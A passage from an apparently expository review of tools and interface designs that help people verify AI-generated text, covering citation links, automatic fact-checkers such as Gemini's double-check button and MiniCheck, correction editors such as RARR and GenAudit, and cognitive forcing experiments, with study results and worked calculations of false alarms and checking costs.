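Participants changed the draft about as much with PaperTrail as without it. The average scores were 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means that the participant left the draft unchanged. Confidence in the edited text was also about the same.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said they depended on the AI more because there was so little time to check it. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable, and one found it cluttered on a small laptop screen.

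The measure may understate the effect because it counts changed words rather than corrected errors. Someone who fixed the one wrong number in a draft of 150 counted words would score 0.993, almost the same as someone who had done nothing, while someone who rephrased every sentence but kept all the errors would appear far less reliant. PaperTrail's cards also described the chatbot's answers to questions, while people were editing a separate draft in another panel. To act on a warning, they had to work out whether the draft had the same problem.

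The drop in trust is also hard to interpret. The PaperTrail and Story Assistant experiments each had 26 participants and used nearly the same trust questionnaire, but trust moved in opposite directions. This is probably because most quotes in Story Assistant had reassuring green underlines, whereas PaperTrail listed omissions in red. Either change in trust could be appropriate if it matched the quality of the text, but neither experiment tested whether it did.

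### Maps of claims across many documents

When there are dozens of sources, readers also need to know which document to open. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that arranges documents on a map. The tool splits each sentence of a summary into claims, and a language model labels every claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. Lines connect the sentences to documents, and colours mark the supporting and contradicting passages.

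In the researchers' example, a summary states that Hurricane Harvey grew rapidly over warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 storm. The tool labels the part about warm water as supported and the part about the storm's strength as contradicted, because one document lists the storm as Category 4. A single citation for the whole sentence could hide this difference.

One version of the map places documents with the strongest evidence nearest to the summary. To set their vertical order, it calculates which part of the summary each document mainly concerns:

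position = sum of (sentence number × similarity) ÷ sum of similarities

A document with a similarity of 0.8 to sentence 1 and 0.2 to sentence 5 gets a position of 1.8, near the top. The average can mislead, because a document equally similar to sentences 1 and 5 gets a position of 3 even if it has nothing to do with sentence 3. Another version puts documents on similar topics close together, so a reader can spot a cluster of documents that the summary ignores.

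Eighteen people used two maps and a plain list, each with a different collection of 60 news articles. All three versions had the same claim labels and links to evidence.

| Layout | Average score on ten tasks | Total time | Confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 6.33 | 12.3 minutes | 5.64 |
| Map arranged by topic | 8.61 | 10.7 minutes | 6.24 |
| Map arranged by summary | 8.61 | 8.2 minutes | 6.31 |

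Most of the improvement came from tasks about relevance, such as identifying the topics in the collection, where the maps raised accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The maps helped much less with finding errors. The topic map raised accuracy in identifying a contradicted claim by about 17 points over the list, but the overall comparison of the three layouts was not significant. The layouts also did not differ significantly in how well people identified a claim without evidence. The labels may explain these results, because people could find a contradicted claim in any layout by looking for its label. The experiment therefore shows that a map helps people navigate many documents, but it can't show whether the links or labels help them catch errors.

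### Why more looking may not improve decisions

Of these five passage-display designs, only the medical summaries and the document map were tested on how well people dealt with false or unsupported claims. The map test did not vary the links, so the evidence that links to passages help people catch errors comes mainly from 20 people answering questions about short medical notes. The finding that clickable sources reduce reliance on wrong answers supports this evidence, but those sources were not links to exact phrases.

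A display could increase hovering or clicking without improving decisions, for example because people check the wrong claims. A reader who hovers over the four true claims about Curie and finds a matching passage each time may assume the fifth is also supported and skip it. Colours can direct attention to doubtful claims, as in Story Assistant, but this helps only if the software marks the right ones.

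Once readers see a passage, they still have to judge whether it supports the claim. It is easy to see that 1934 and 1936 differ, but harder to recognise that a genuine document, such as the council notice that Grok cited, is not evidence for a claim. Short extracts can make this harder by removing context, as with the police officer's name. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that easier access to passages could make reading shallower, because people may look only at the linked ones. A patient who did this could miss a change of medicine that the summary omitted.

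A reader who finds an error in a chat may only need to ignore one sentence, but a reader who finds one in a 300-word draft has to rewrite the sentence and any others that depend on it. The links in PaperTrail made evidence easier to find, but participants still had to make every correction themselves.

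## Automatic checking of claims against outside evidence

An automatic fact-checker searches for evidence on each claim in an answer, assesses whether the evidence supports the claim, and displays the verdict. A link to a passage leaves that assessment to the reader. Because the evidence comes from outside the model, the checker can expose errors that a consistency check would miss. But a wrong verdict can reassure someone who would otherwise have read the source.

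### From an answer to a set of labels

Suppose a checker receives the answer about Marie Curie, which ends with the false statement "She died in 1936". A typical checker works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, so the last one becomes "Marie Curie died in 1936".
3. The software turns the claim into search queries, such as "Marie Curie date of death", and collects passages from the results.
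4. A language model compares the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or are insufficient to judge it. "She died on 4 July 1934" contradicts this one.
5. The interface converts the verdict into a label, such as a red mark on the sentence.

An error at any step can change the label, as these invented examples show.

| Step | Error | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
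| Split | The model overlooks the claim about her death | No label on the false date |
| Rewrite | "First woman professor at the University of Paris" becomes "Marie Curie was the first woman professor" | "Contradicted" on a true claim |
| Search | The results cover only her Nobel Prizes | "Insufficient evidence" on the false date |
| Judge | The model mistakes the year of a memorial event, 1936, for the year of her death | "Supported" on the false date |
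| Display | One colour stands for both "contradicted" and "insufficient evidence" | No way to tell a refuted claim from an obscure one |

In the rewriting example, the judge would be correct about the sentence it received, because Laura Bassi was a professor in Bologna in the eighteenth century. Adding too much context can also make a true claim fail the check. If the model rewrote the claim about the 1911 prize as "Marie Curie, who died in 1936, won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the judge could reject it because the added date of death is wrong.

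Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the part that is false. For example, the statement "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize for her work on mobile X-ray units" is false because she won it for discovering radium and polonium. If a checker split the statement into "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize" and "Curie worked on mobile X-ray units", both claims would pass because both are true.

The checker also needs a rule for passages that disagree. If one contradicting page is enough to flag a claim, an inaccurate page can get a true claim flagged. If the checker follows the majority, it will accept an error that many sites have copied from one another. Giving more weight to reliable sites avoids some of these mistakes, but someone has to rate the sites.

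### Google's double-check button

Google added a checker of this kind to its consumer chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in September 2023. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced the feature for answers in English. Bard already had a "Google it" button, which sent the user's query to the search engine and left the user to compare the results with the answer. After the change, the button made Bard search for web content about the answer and highlight the statements it could evaluate. The user could click a highlighted phrase to see what the search had found.

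Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from March 2026, explains the colours:

| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
| Orange | The search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There is too little information to evaluate the statement, or it isn't meant as a fact |

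Orange could therefore mean that an encyclopedia gave a different year for Curie's death, or that nobody had written about the subject online, which is common for true statements about obscure people. A sentence with no highlight could be an opinion or a factual claim the software couldn't evaluate. Readers probably couldn't have distinguished "nothing relevant", which produced a warning, from "too little information", which didn't.

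Green highlights came with a link, but Gemini had not necessarily used the linked page to write the answer. The search that found the page began only when the user clicked to check the finished answer.

Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes an error that the feature caught on the day of its launch. Bard had credited Radiohead with six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards, and the feature highlighted the sentence because search results contradicted it. Radiohead has never won a Brit Award, but the highlight covered the whole sentence, including the Grammys, so the reader had to open the evidence to find out which number was wrong.

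Google did not run the check automatically. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product there, told Platformer that it was often unnecessary, for instance when Bard had written a poem or drafted an e-mail. That is reasonable for poems, but people who didn't suspect an error had little reason to look for one. By 2026 the option was in a menu under the answer, was available only to signed-in users, and skipped code and some tables. People rarely click on cited sources, so it seems unlikely that many used the check regularly.

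Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design advice, presents the feature as a good example of making clear how well a system works. While users waited, they saw the stages of the check, from searching Google to evaluating the statements, and afterwards they could open an explanation of the colours. Microsoft calls the experience proactive, although users had to request the check. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a product's users.

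Google appears to have withdrawn the feature in mid-2026. The British edition of Google's help index still listed double-checking in late May, but the American edition had dropped it from the page's title by late August. In October, the new version of the help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, had neither instructions for double-checking nor the old warning that Gemini can be wrong even when it shows sources. Google's *Release Notes* for Gemini from September 2025 to July 2026 don't announce a withdrawal, so some users may still have the button.

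Gemini still has a "Sources" button, which appears under some answers and opens a panel of links. These can include pages that are merely related to the answer. The panel doesn't use green and orange to distinguish supporting evidence from contradicting evidence, so readers must again make that judgement themselves.

### Checking against a supplied document

A developer whose product answers questions from a fixed set of documents can skip the web search. The checker then only has to establish whether those documents support the answer (groundedness). Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built *MiniCheck*, a small open model, for this purpose. It takes a document and a sentence and returns the probability that the document supports the sentence. The developer can flag, hide or rewrite sentences that score below a chosen threshold.

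If the document is long, the software splits it into chunks, scores the sentence against each chunk and keeps the highest score. This should work for the date of Curie's death, because a single chunk of her biography would contain the year. It could fail for the true statement that her two Nobel Prizes were eight years apart if one chunk mentions the 1903 prize and another mentions the 1911 prize.

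MiniCheck labels each sentence as either supported or unsupported by a document, so a sentence that the document contradicts gets the same label as one it never mentions. These two labels may be enough for a hospital that wants every sentence to come from its guidelines. But someone correcting an answer would want to know the difference, because a contradicted claim needs to be changed, while an unmentioned one needs to be checked against another source.

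To measure accuracy, Tang and colleagues combined several collections of claims that people had labelled by hand. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged) ÷ 2

A checker that passes every claim has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare errors are. MiniCheck's main version, with 770 million parameters, scored about 75%, roughly the same as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. That score is far from reliable, since a checker could reach it by flagging 80% of the unsupported claims and 30% of the supported ones. Models of late 2026 probably do better than GPT-4 did, but a developer who wants to check every sentence cheaply may still choose a small model.

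Even a checker with a perfect score on this test would approve the old £8.86 asylum allowance if the supplied page was out of date.

### Checking against the open web

A web checker aims at factuality, so it has to find evidence and decide which pages to believe before it can judge anything. Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2025), in *Veracity*, describe an open-source system that does this for claims from any source, including social media. A reader who doubted the Curie answer could paste in "Marie Curie died in 1936". A language model would decide whether it needed to search, retrieve pages if so, and return several things:

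- a reliability score from 0%, for completely false or unreliable, to 100%, for completely true or reliable
- a written explanation of the score
- advice on whether to share the claim, which is positive only above 60%
- the list of sources, with ratings of their credibility from earlier research
- the number of sources and their average credibility

The sources and their credibility ratings are useful because they let the reader question the verdict, but the average rating is less useful. For example, if three reputable sites rated 0.9 described Curie's career and one poor site rated 0.3 supplied the date, the average would be a fairly high 0.75, even though the verdict on the date would depend entirely on the poor site. When the model skips the search, its score comes from the same kind of memory that produces hallucinations.

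The reliability score is ambiguous, like other percentages. A score of 50% could mean that half of a statement is true, that the sources disagree, or that there is little evidence. The threshold for sharing is also lenient. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 38% of claims scoring 62% would be false, and Veracity would still recommend sharing them.

Curtis and colleagues modelled the interface on messaging apps such as WhatsApp to make it feel familiar and trustworthy, but a familiar layout would inspire as much trust in wrong verdicts as in right ones. Users can rate each analysis from one to five stars and add comments, which the researchers want to use to improve the system. But people who need a fact-checker often can't tell whether its verdict is right, so the ratings may partly reflect whether users like the verdict. The paper doesn't report a test of the system's accuracy or its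 effect on users.

Curtis and colleagues cite other work, including *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that AI can outperform human fact-checkers. That study introduced SAFE, a checker that splits a long answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and rates each claim after repeated Google searches. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76.

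If those 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE disagreed with the crowd workers and was wrong on about 7% of all the claims (0.28 × 0.24). Its true error rate could be higher, because SAFE and the workers may sometimes have agreed on a wrong verdict. The workers were also not professional fact-checkers, and they judged the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Some of the disagreements may therefore be over claims that are true but not supported by Wikipedia, or supported by Wikipedia but false.

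In later research on probes, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet use web search to label names, dates and other details. When they planted errors to test this process, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. These two rates are more informative than a single accuracy figure because they separate missed errors from false alarms. Real errors might be harder to catch than planted ones, since a model may have learned them from web pages that the checker also finds.

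### How many flags are false alarms

Suppose an answer service produces 100 claims, of which 5 are false. A checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average it raises:

correct flags = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alarms = 95 × 0.10 = 9.5

The checker gets most claims right, but only 4 of its 13.5 flags, or 30%, are on false claims. True claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than the false claims do. The percentage of flags that are correct depends heavily on the number of errors in the text.

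| False claims per 100 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |

The Curie answer, with one false claim in five, corresponds to the second row. As models improve, a product moves down the table, and a smaller share of its warnings are correct even if the checker stays just as good. A checker with the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured would do worse. Given 100 claims, 5 of them false, it would raise about 4 correct flags and 15 false alarms.

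A checker can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the original example, 30% of the flagged claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims. At 40 seconds per check, a reader who checks only the flagged claims finds 4 errors in 540 seconds, or one every 135 seconds, compared with one every 800 seconds when checking claims at random. Only about 1.2% of the unflagged claims are false.

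This benefit depends on how the reader responds to flags. A reader who rejects every flagged claim avoids 4 false claims but also rejects 9.5 true ones. After too many false alarms, a reader may start to ignore every flag.

A checker that flags fewer claims raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. If 5 of 100 claims were false, and the checker flagged half of those and only 2% of the true ones, it would raise 2.5 correct flags and 1.9 false alarms on average. More than half of its flags would be right, but it would miss 2.5 errors, compared with 1 at the looser setting. For drug doses, the looser setting is probably better despite the extra work.

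### Explanations can mislead, too

A verdict usually comes with a justification, either an explanation by the model or the passages that the search found. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, using experiments in which 80 crowd workers decided whether claims were true. Workers who read the model's explanations were about as accurate as those who read retrieved passages, and significantly faster.

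Although the averages were similar, the kinds of mistakes differed. People tended to believe the model's explanation even when it was wrong. A passage provides evidence without a verdict, so a reader who sees "She died on 4 July 1934" in a passage about Curie can reach the right conclusion even if the model has misjudged the claim. An explanation that Curie "died in 1936 after a long illness, as her biographers record" gives the reader no evidence to check the claim against. This result fits the earlier finding that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers while clickable sources reduced it.

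Si and colleagues also had the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than with passages alone. Showing an explanation together with the passages did not improve on passages alone either, although the explanation could have pointed out what to confirm in the passages. Perhaps people who had a fluent summary read the passages less carefully, much as the reasoning diagram in the medical experiment reduced checking.

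The experiments used a model from 2023. A newer model would be wrong less often, which would raise the average accuracy of people who read its explanations. It might also write more persuasive explanations when it is wrong, so each error may be no less harmful.

Sun's University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its verdict, and useful if it helps people do their task. The invented sentence about Curie's biographers is plausible, but it isn't faithful if the model never retrieved a biography, and it would mislead someone checking the date. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Usefulness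 has to be tested with people, and the thesis includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help them validate a fact-checker's verdicts.

Another chapter describes a method for explaining a checker's uncertainty rather than its verdict. The method identifies where the claim and the passages agree or conflict, then has the model describe those places. For the Curie claim, a verdict with a score might read "probably false, 62%", while an explanation of the uncertainty could be that an obituary gives 1934 and an undated web page gives 1936. The reader could then settle the matter by considering which source is more likely to be right, which a percentage doesn't allow. In the human evaluation, people rated such explanations as more helpful than those from a simpler prompt, but these ratings don't show that people reach the right verdict more often.

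## Editing tools that propose factual corrections

A fact-checker that labels "She died in 1936" as contradicted leaves the false date in the answer, so the reader has to work out what to write instead. An editing tool proposes the new wording. This is most useful to people who need the text itself, for a report or an e-mail, but the tool can also introduce new errors.

### From a flag to an edit

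With the answer about Marie Curie, a typical tool would work as follows:

1. The software locates the smallest piece of text that seems wrong, which is "1936" and not the whole sentence.
2. It searches for "When did Marie Curie die?" and finds the passage "She died on 4 July 1934".
3. A language model rewrites the sentence to agree with the passage, changing as little as possible.
4. The interface crosses out "1936", puts "1934" next to it in another colour, and displays the passage.
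5. The user accepts the edit, rejects it or types something else, such as "July 1934".

RELIC also lets readers correct a claim, but its alternatives come from the model's other answers, not from outside evidence.

Accepting the edit changes the text but not the model, which is as likely to produce "1936" as before. If the software includes the corrected text with the user's next question, the model may use the right date for the rest of that conversation. But anyone who asks about Curie in a new conversation can get the same error and have to correct it again.

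Many errors can't be fixed by swapping one phrase for another. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, divide errors into six types, shown here with invented examples:

| Type of error | Example | Suitable edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | She died in 1936. | Replace the year |
| Relation | She was Pierre Curie's daughter. | Replace "daughter" with "wife" |
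| Contradicted sentence | She never worked in France. | Delete |
| Invented | Her novel *The Radium Road* sold well. | Delete |
| Subjective | She was the greatest scientist of her age. | Delete or mark as opinion |
| Unverifiable | She hummed while she worked. | Delete or mark as unverified |

In answers by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, 48% of the errors that annotators found were wrong entities, and only another few per cent were wrong relations. For the remaining errors, nearly half of the total, the tool would have to remove or mark a statement. Being sure that a statement has no support anywhere is harder than replacing a wrong year with the right one.

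### Support gained and meaning preserved

Researchers often compare automatic editors with RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022). *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), for example, still uses it as a baseline. RARR is designed to correct text from any language model without changing that model. It turns a passage into questions, searches the web for each one and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract. A language model then answers the question from the passage and from the extract, and RARR edits the passage only if the answers differ. It discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the text.

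Comparing answers prevents many unnecessary edits. With this step switched off, the editor replaced ocean currents with ships' ballast water in a statement about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, because a general page about invasive species mentioned ballast water.

Gao and colleagues used two measures, because an editor could make every sentence supported by replacing the answer with a copy of a web page:

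attribution = sentences fully supported by the evidence ÷ all sentences

preservation = 1 − character changes ÷ characters in the original

Preservation can't fall below 0, and it is also 0 if human raters decide the edit changed the intent of the text. "She died in 1936." has 17 characters, so correcting the last digit gives a preservation of 1 − 1/17, or about 0.94. The table shows the results for long answers to factual questions.

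| Editor (Gao and colleagues) | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences, often cut a passage down to one sentence. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, tended to rewrite the text in its own style. RARR kept far more of the original but improved its support from evidence less. Over half of the sentences were still not fully supported, partly because RARR usually keeps claims for which it finds no evidence. The researchers edited 30 passages by hand and achieved full support with 88% preservation, so a much better editor is possible.

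Mishra and colleagues trained a small model, FAVA, specifically for editing. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into about 35,000 passages, then trained FAVA to mark and correct the errors using retrieved documents. FAVA raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 66.7% to 70.0% in ChatGPT's biographies, and from 42.5% to 51.8% in biographies by Alpaca 13B, a weaker open model. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies, the share fell to 58.6%, or to 62.7% with retrieved documents. These scores don't show how much correct information the edits removed.

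*FRED* (2025) reports that dedicated training can still help models find errors. On FAVA's data, a fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-4 detected them better than OpenAI's much larger o3. But a trained editor may not work well on other kinds of text. When other researchers tested FAVA on summaries of news, medical conversations and Reddit posts, it found only 14% of the wrong words, and 69% of the words it flagged were correct.

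*FactCorrector* (2026) reports that its editor corrected 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones. If 20 of 100 claims were false, an editor with these rates would correct about 13 of them and lose about 22 true ones. It would lose more claims than it corrected whenever fewer than about 29% were false. A lost claim may be missing rather than replaced by a false one, but these rates are a good reason to ask the user before applying such edits.

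### How corrections go wrong

An editing tool can introduce an error by misinterpreting genuine evidence. RARR received a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988. It found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that showed repeats, and changed "NBC" to "MeTV". The edited answer was false but came with a link that seemed to support it, so readers were probably more likely to believe it than an unsourced error.

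RARR searches with neutral questions to avoid favouring pages that repeat the claim. In one example, searching for the statement that California produces the most peaches found an article that agreed, while asking which state produces the most peaches found a newer article that named South Carolina.

A correct edit can leave the rest of an answer inconsistent. One answer claimed that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but did not change the conclusion. Its revisions lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points on yes-or-no questions that require reasoning, but raised it by about 5% on factual questions.

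### Accepting or rejecting each edit

An interface can protect users from some of these mistakes by asking them to approve each change. Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) built GenAudit, a tool for checking text based on a reference document, such as a summary of a medical consultation. It shows the document beside the summary, with unsupported words in red and suggested replacements in green. Pointing at a sentence highlights the evidence for it. Users can accept or reject an edit or write their own, then run the check again.

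GenAudit was tested on eight language models' summaries of 90 documents, including news articles, medical conversations and Reddit posts. Hired annotators reviewed its edits and looked for errors it had missed. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong. GenAudit flagged 40% of these, and 95% of the words it flagged were wrong. Annotators accepted 78% of its replacements, but GenAudit mostly deleted text, removing 1.69% of the words and adding only 0.18%.

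GPT-4, prompted to do the same job, found about as many errors, but only 28.5% of the words it flagged were wrong. It also changed far more of the text, deleting nearly 6% of the words and adding nearly 9%. A user would have had to reject most of its changes to keep the correct text.

GenAudit has a setting that makes it suggest more edits. This can raise the share of wrong words it finds from about 40% to 60%, but the share of flagged words that are wrong then falls from 95% to 40%. In a 1,000-word text with 40 wrong words, the tool would flag 24 of the wrong words instead of 16, but it would also flag 36 correct words instead of 1.

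Krishna and colleagues also tested whether GenAudit helps people find errors. They gave 23 candidates a trial task and kept the four who did best. These four had three minutes to check each of 96 summaries of news articles, and they saw GenAudit's suggestions for half of them. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the suggestions and 79.4% with them, a significant difference.

This is good evidence that suggested edits can help careful people who are looking for errors. But it comes from four selected people, and the researchers planted extra errors because the summaries contained so few. Ordinary users who rarely see errors would probably check less carefully. The result also covers only errors found, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions led people to change correct words.

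Some later work evaluates the corrected text rather than how people use the corrections. For *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), 25 computer science students compared news summaries revised by RARR and another self-correction method, mainly to test whether automatic quality scores matched human judgement.

A thorough check of a text takes much longer than three minutes. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked doctors to validate summaries of medical notes, along with the summaries' links, and to propose fixes. Each summary typically took 10 to 25 minutes, though it was only about 150 words long.

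### Warnings about new information

Editing tools that improve style can add false facts too. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, surveyed 64 American office workers, 17% of whom said they copied a language model's revised draft in full. The researchers then built InkSync, an editor that breaks a revision into separate edits for the user to accept or dismiss. It has three safeguards:

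- **Warn.** If an edit adds information that wasn't in the draft, a warning appears beside it.
- **Verify.** The user can click for suggested web searches, then mark the edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain.
- **Audit.** A separate view highlights all the text that came from the model, so that the author or someone else can check it later.

The warning means that an edit adds new information, whether or not that information is true. Changing Curie's date from 1936 to 1934 would trigger the same warning as changing it from 1934 to 1936. Detecting new information is much easier than judging whether it is true. GPT-4's decisions on whether an edit contained new information matched a manual review for 97.5% of 200 edits.

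In the experiment, 35 people adapted a travel agency's e-mail for a customer going to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers made about half of the suggested edits inaccurate by instructing the model to include subtle errors in some replies.

| Average per person (Laban and colleagues) | Without warnings or verification | With warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
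| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits prevented | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The features nearly doubled the share of inaccurate edits that people kept out, but people still accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits. Lack of time was probably one reason. People spent an average of 44 seconds on each verification, so checking all the edits, of which there were 6.2 on average, would have taken about four and a half minutes of a five-minute task. They started only 2.1 verifications on average. The comparison leaves out how many accurate edits people dismissed, so it can't show whether they became better at telling accurate edits from inaccurate ones or just more cautious.

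Participants then audited e-mails from the earlier tasks. For e-mails written with the warnings, editing and auditing together prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. The auditors therefore caught about half of those the writers had missed. They were told to check every passage from the model, whereas the writers also had an e-mail to finish.

These results come from a setting where half the edits were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, finding one by random checks would take nearly 15 minutes instead of 88 seconds, and the warnings would appear just as often. People would have good reason to stop checking, and InkSync has a button that accepts all of the chat assistant's edits at once.

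### Editing the model's reasoning

*Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, April 2026) edits the written reasoning that leads to a verdict, whereas the tools above edit a finished text. In one of the paper's examples, a model relied on an inauthentic source and treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns. A fact-checker can point out these mistakes in ordinary language. An editor model then removes or rewrites the faulty steps, or adds guidance at the end of the reasoning. The software deletes the old verdict, and the original model continues from the edited reasoning to a new verdict.

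In an ordinary chat, the fact-checker's correction comes after the faulty reasoning, which stays in the text that the model reads. Sahnan and colleagues argue mathematically that this puts dialogue at a disadvantage. They make two main assumptions:

- The model can take in only a limited amount of information from feedback, and the limit is the same for dialogue and editing.
- As long as an important false step remains in the text, it raises the expected error of the verdict by at least some amount β, which is greater than 0, however clearly the user corrects it.

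If E is the lowest expected error possible once the false step is gone, it follows that:

lowest error with dialogue ≥ E + β > E ≥ lowest error with editing

The advantage depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If a model can fully disregard a step after the user has corrected it, β is 0 and the advantage disappears. The result also applies to the best possible edit, not the one the editor model will make. It also assumes that the written reasoning determines the verdict, which may not be true if the model partly relies on information it never wrote down.

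In the main test, another language model took the role of the fact-checker and could consult the published fact-check. The systems had to choose the label that professional fact-checkers had given each claim, such as "mostly false". The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Method (Sahnan and colleagues) | 987 claims from four fact-checking sites | 172 ambiguous claims from Snopes |
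|---|---|---|
| Model without feedback | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Guidance added to the reasoning, nothing removed | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Full editing of the reasoning | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Feedback from a model that has read the answer should help, so comparing full editing with dialogue is more informative. Full editing led dialogue by 0.04 on both sets, but the 95% confidence intervals were −0.04 to 0.12 and −0.001 to 0.14, so chance could explain either difference. The lead also shrank to 0.02 with a larger model. Adding guidance without removing the false steps did almost as well as full editing, which suggests that β is small or that the editor often fails to remove the right steps.

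Five people, two of them professional fact-checkers, also tried both methods on a total of 14 claims. Overall, they preferred editing and found it took less effort. In the chats, the model sometimes forgot the claim it was checking. But in one case the editor misinterpreted the feedback and changed the wrong part of the reasoning, and the participant struggled to correct it. Another participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the tool was revising the existing reasoning. Showing each proposed change for approval, as GenAudit does, might have helped both of them. Sahnan and colleagues recommend letting users inspect the edits.

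### Omissions

All of these tools look for errors in existing text. If the Curie answer left out her 1911 Nobel Prize, the tools would have no phrase to highlight, and the remaining claims about her prizes could all pass the check.

A user who notices an omission can ask the model to fix it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this with answers into which a language model had inserted errors, including the omission of crucial information. The same model wrote short messages like those a user might send. When a message identified the problem without giving the solution, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 94.6% of the answers with omissions, compared with 84.0% without a message. But the model that wrote the messages had information about what was missing, which a user may not have. Someone who asks who Marie Curie was may not know that she won a second Nobel Prize,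 so they would have no reason to ask about it.

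## Workflows that lead people to check an answer

Warnings, links and suggested edits help only people who stop to use them. An interface can also change how people work, for example by asking users for their own answer first or requiring them to confirm a step before they continue. These designs take extra effort to use, so designers need to know when a check is worth the time.

### When a check pays

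A check pays when its expected saving exceeds its cost:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, and a check takes 2 minutes. Checking an answer then prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.80 × 30 = 2.4 minutes, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes. If only 5% of answers are wrong, it prevents an average loss of 1.2 minutes, so it is quicker not to check. Checking saves time on average only if more than about 8.3% of answers are wrong.

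A more accurate model can therefore result in more missed errors if the user stops checking. A user who checks every answer misses 2 errors when the model makes 10 in 100 answers, but a user who checks none misses all 5 when a better model makes only 5. The user still benefits, because the average time spent on checks and errors falls from 2.6 minutes per answer to 1.5. But a colleague or customer who relies on the user's work receives more than twice as many errors.

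Checking can be worthwhile even when errors are rare if the check is faster or better targeted. At an error rate of 5%, a link to the right passage would make checking worthwhile again if it cut the time to one minute. A detector that picked out claims with a 30% chance of being false would also make it worthwhile, since each check would then save 7.2 minutes on average. If a mistake wasted five hours instead of 30 minutes, a two-minute check would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.8%.

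The calculation leaves out the risk that a check leads someone to reject a correct answer. It also assumes that users know how often the model is wrong, but few do.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption at the moment of decision that pushes people to think a problem through instead of relying on a rule of thumb. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for advice from an AI:

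- **Update.** People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** The suggestion appeared only after 30 seconds.
- **On demand.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For each picture of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements with an explanation, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Other participants either saw the suggestion immediately or worked without AI. Some of those who saw it immediately also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain.

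| Group (Buçinca and colleagues) | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

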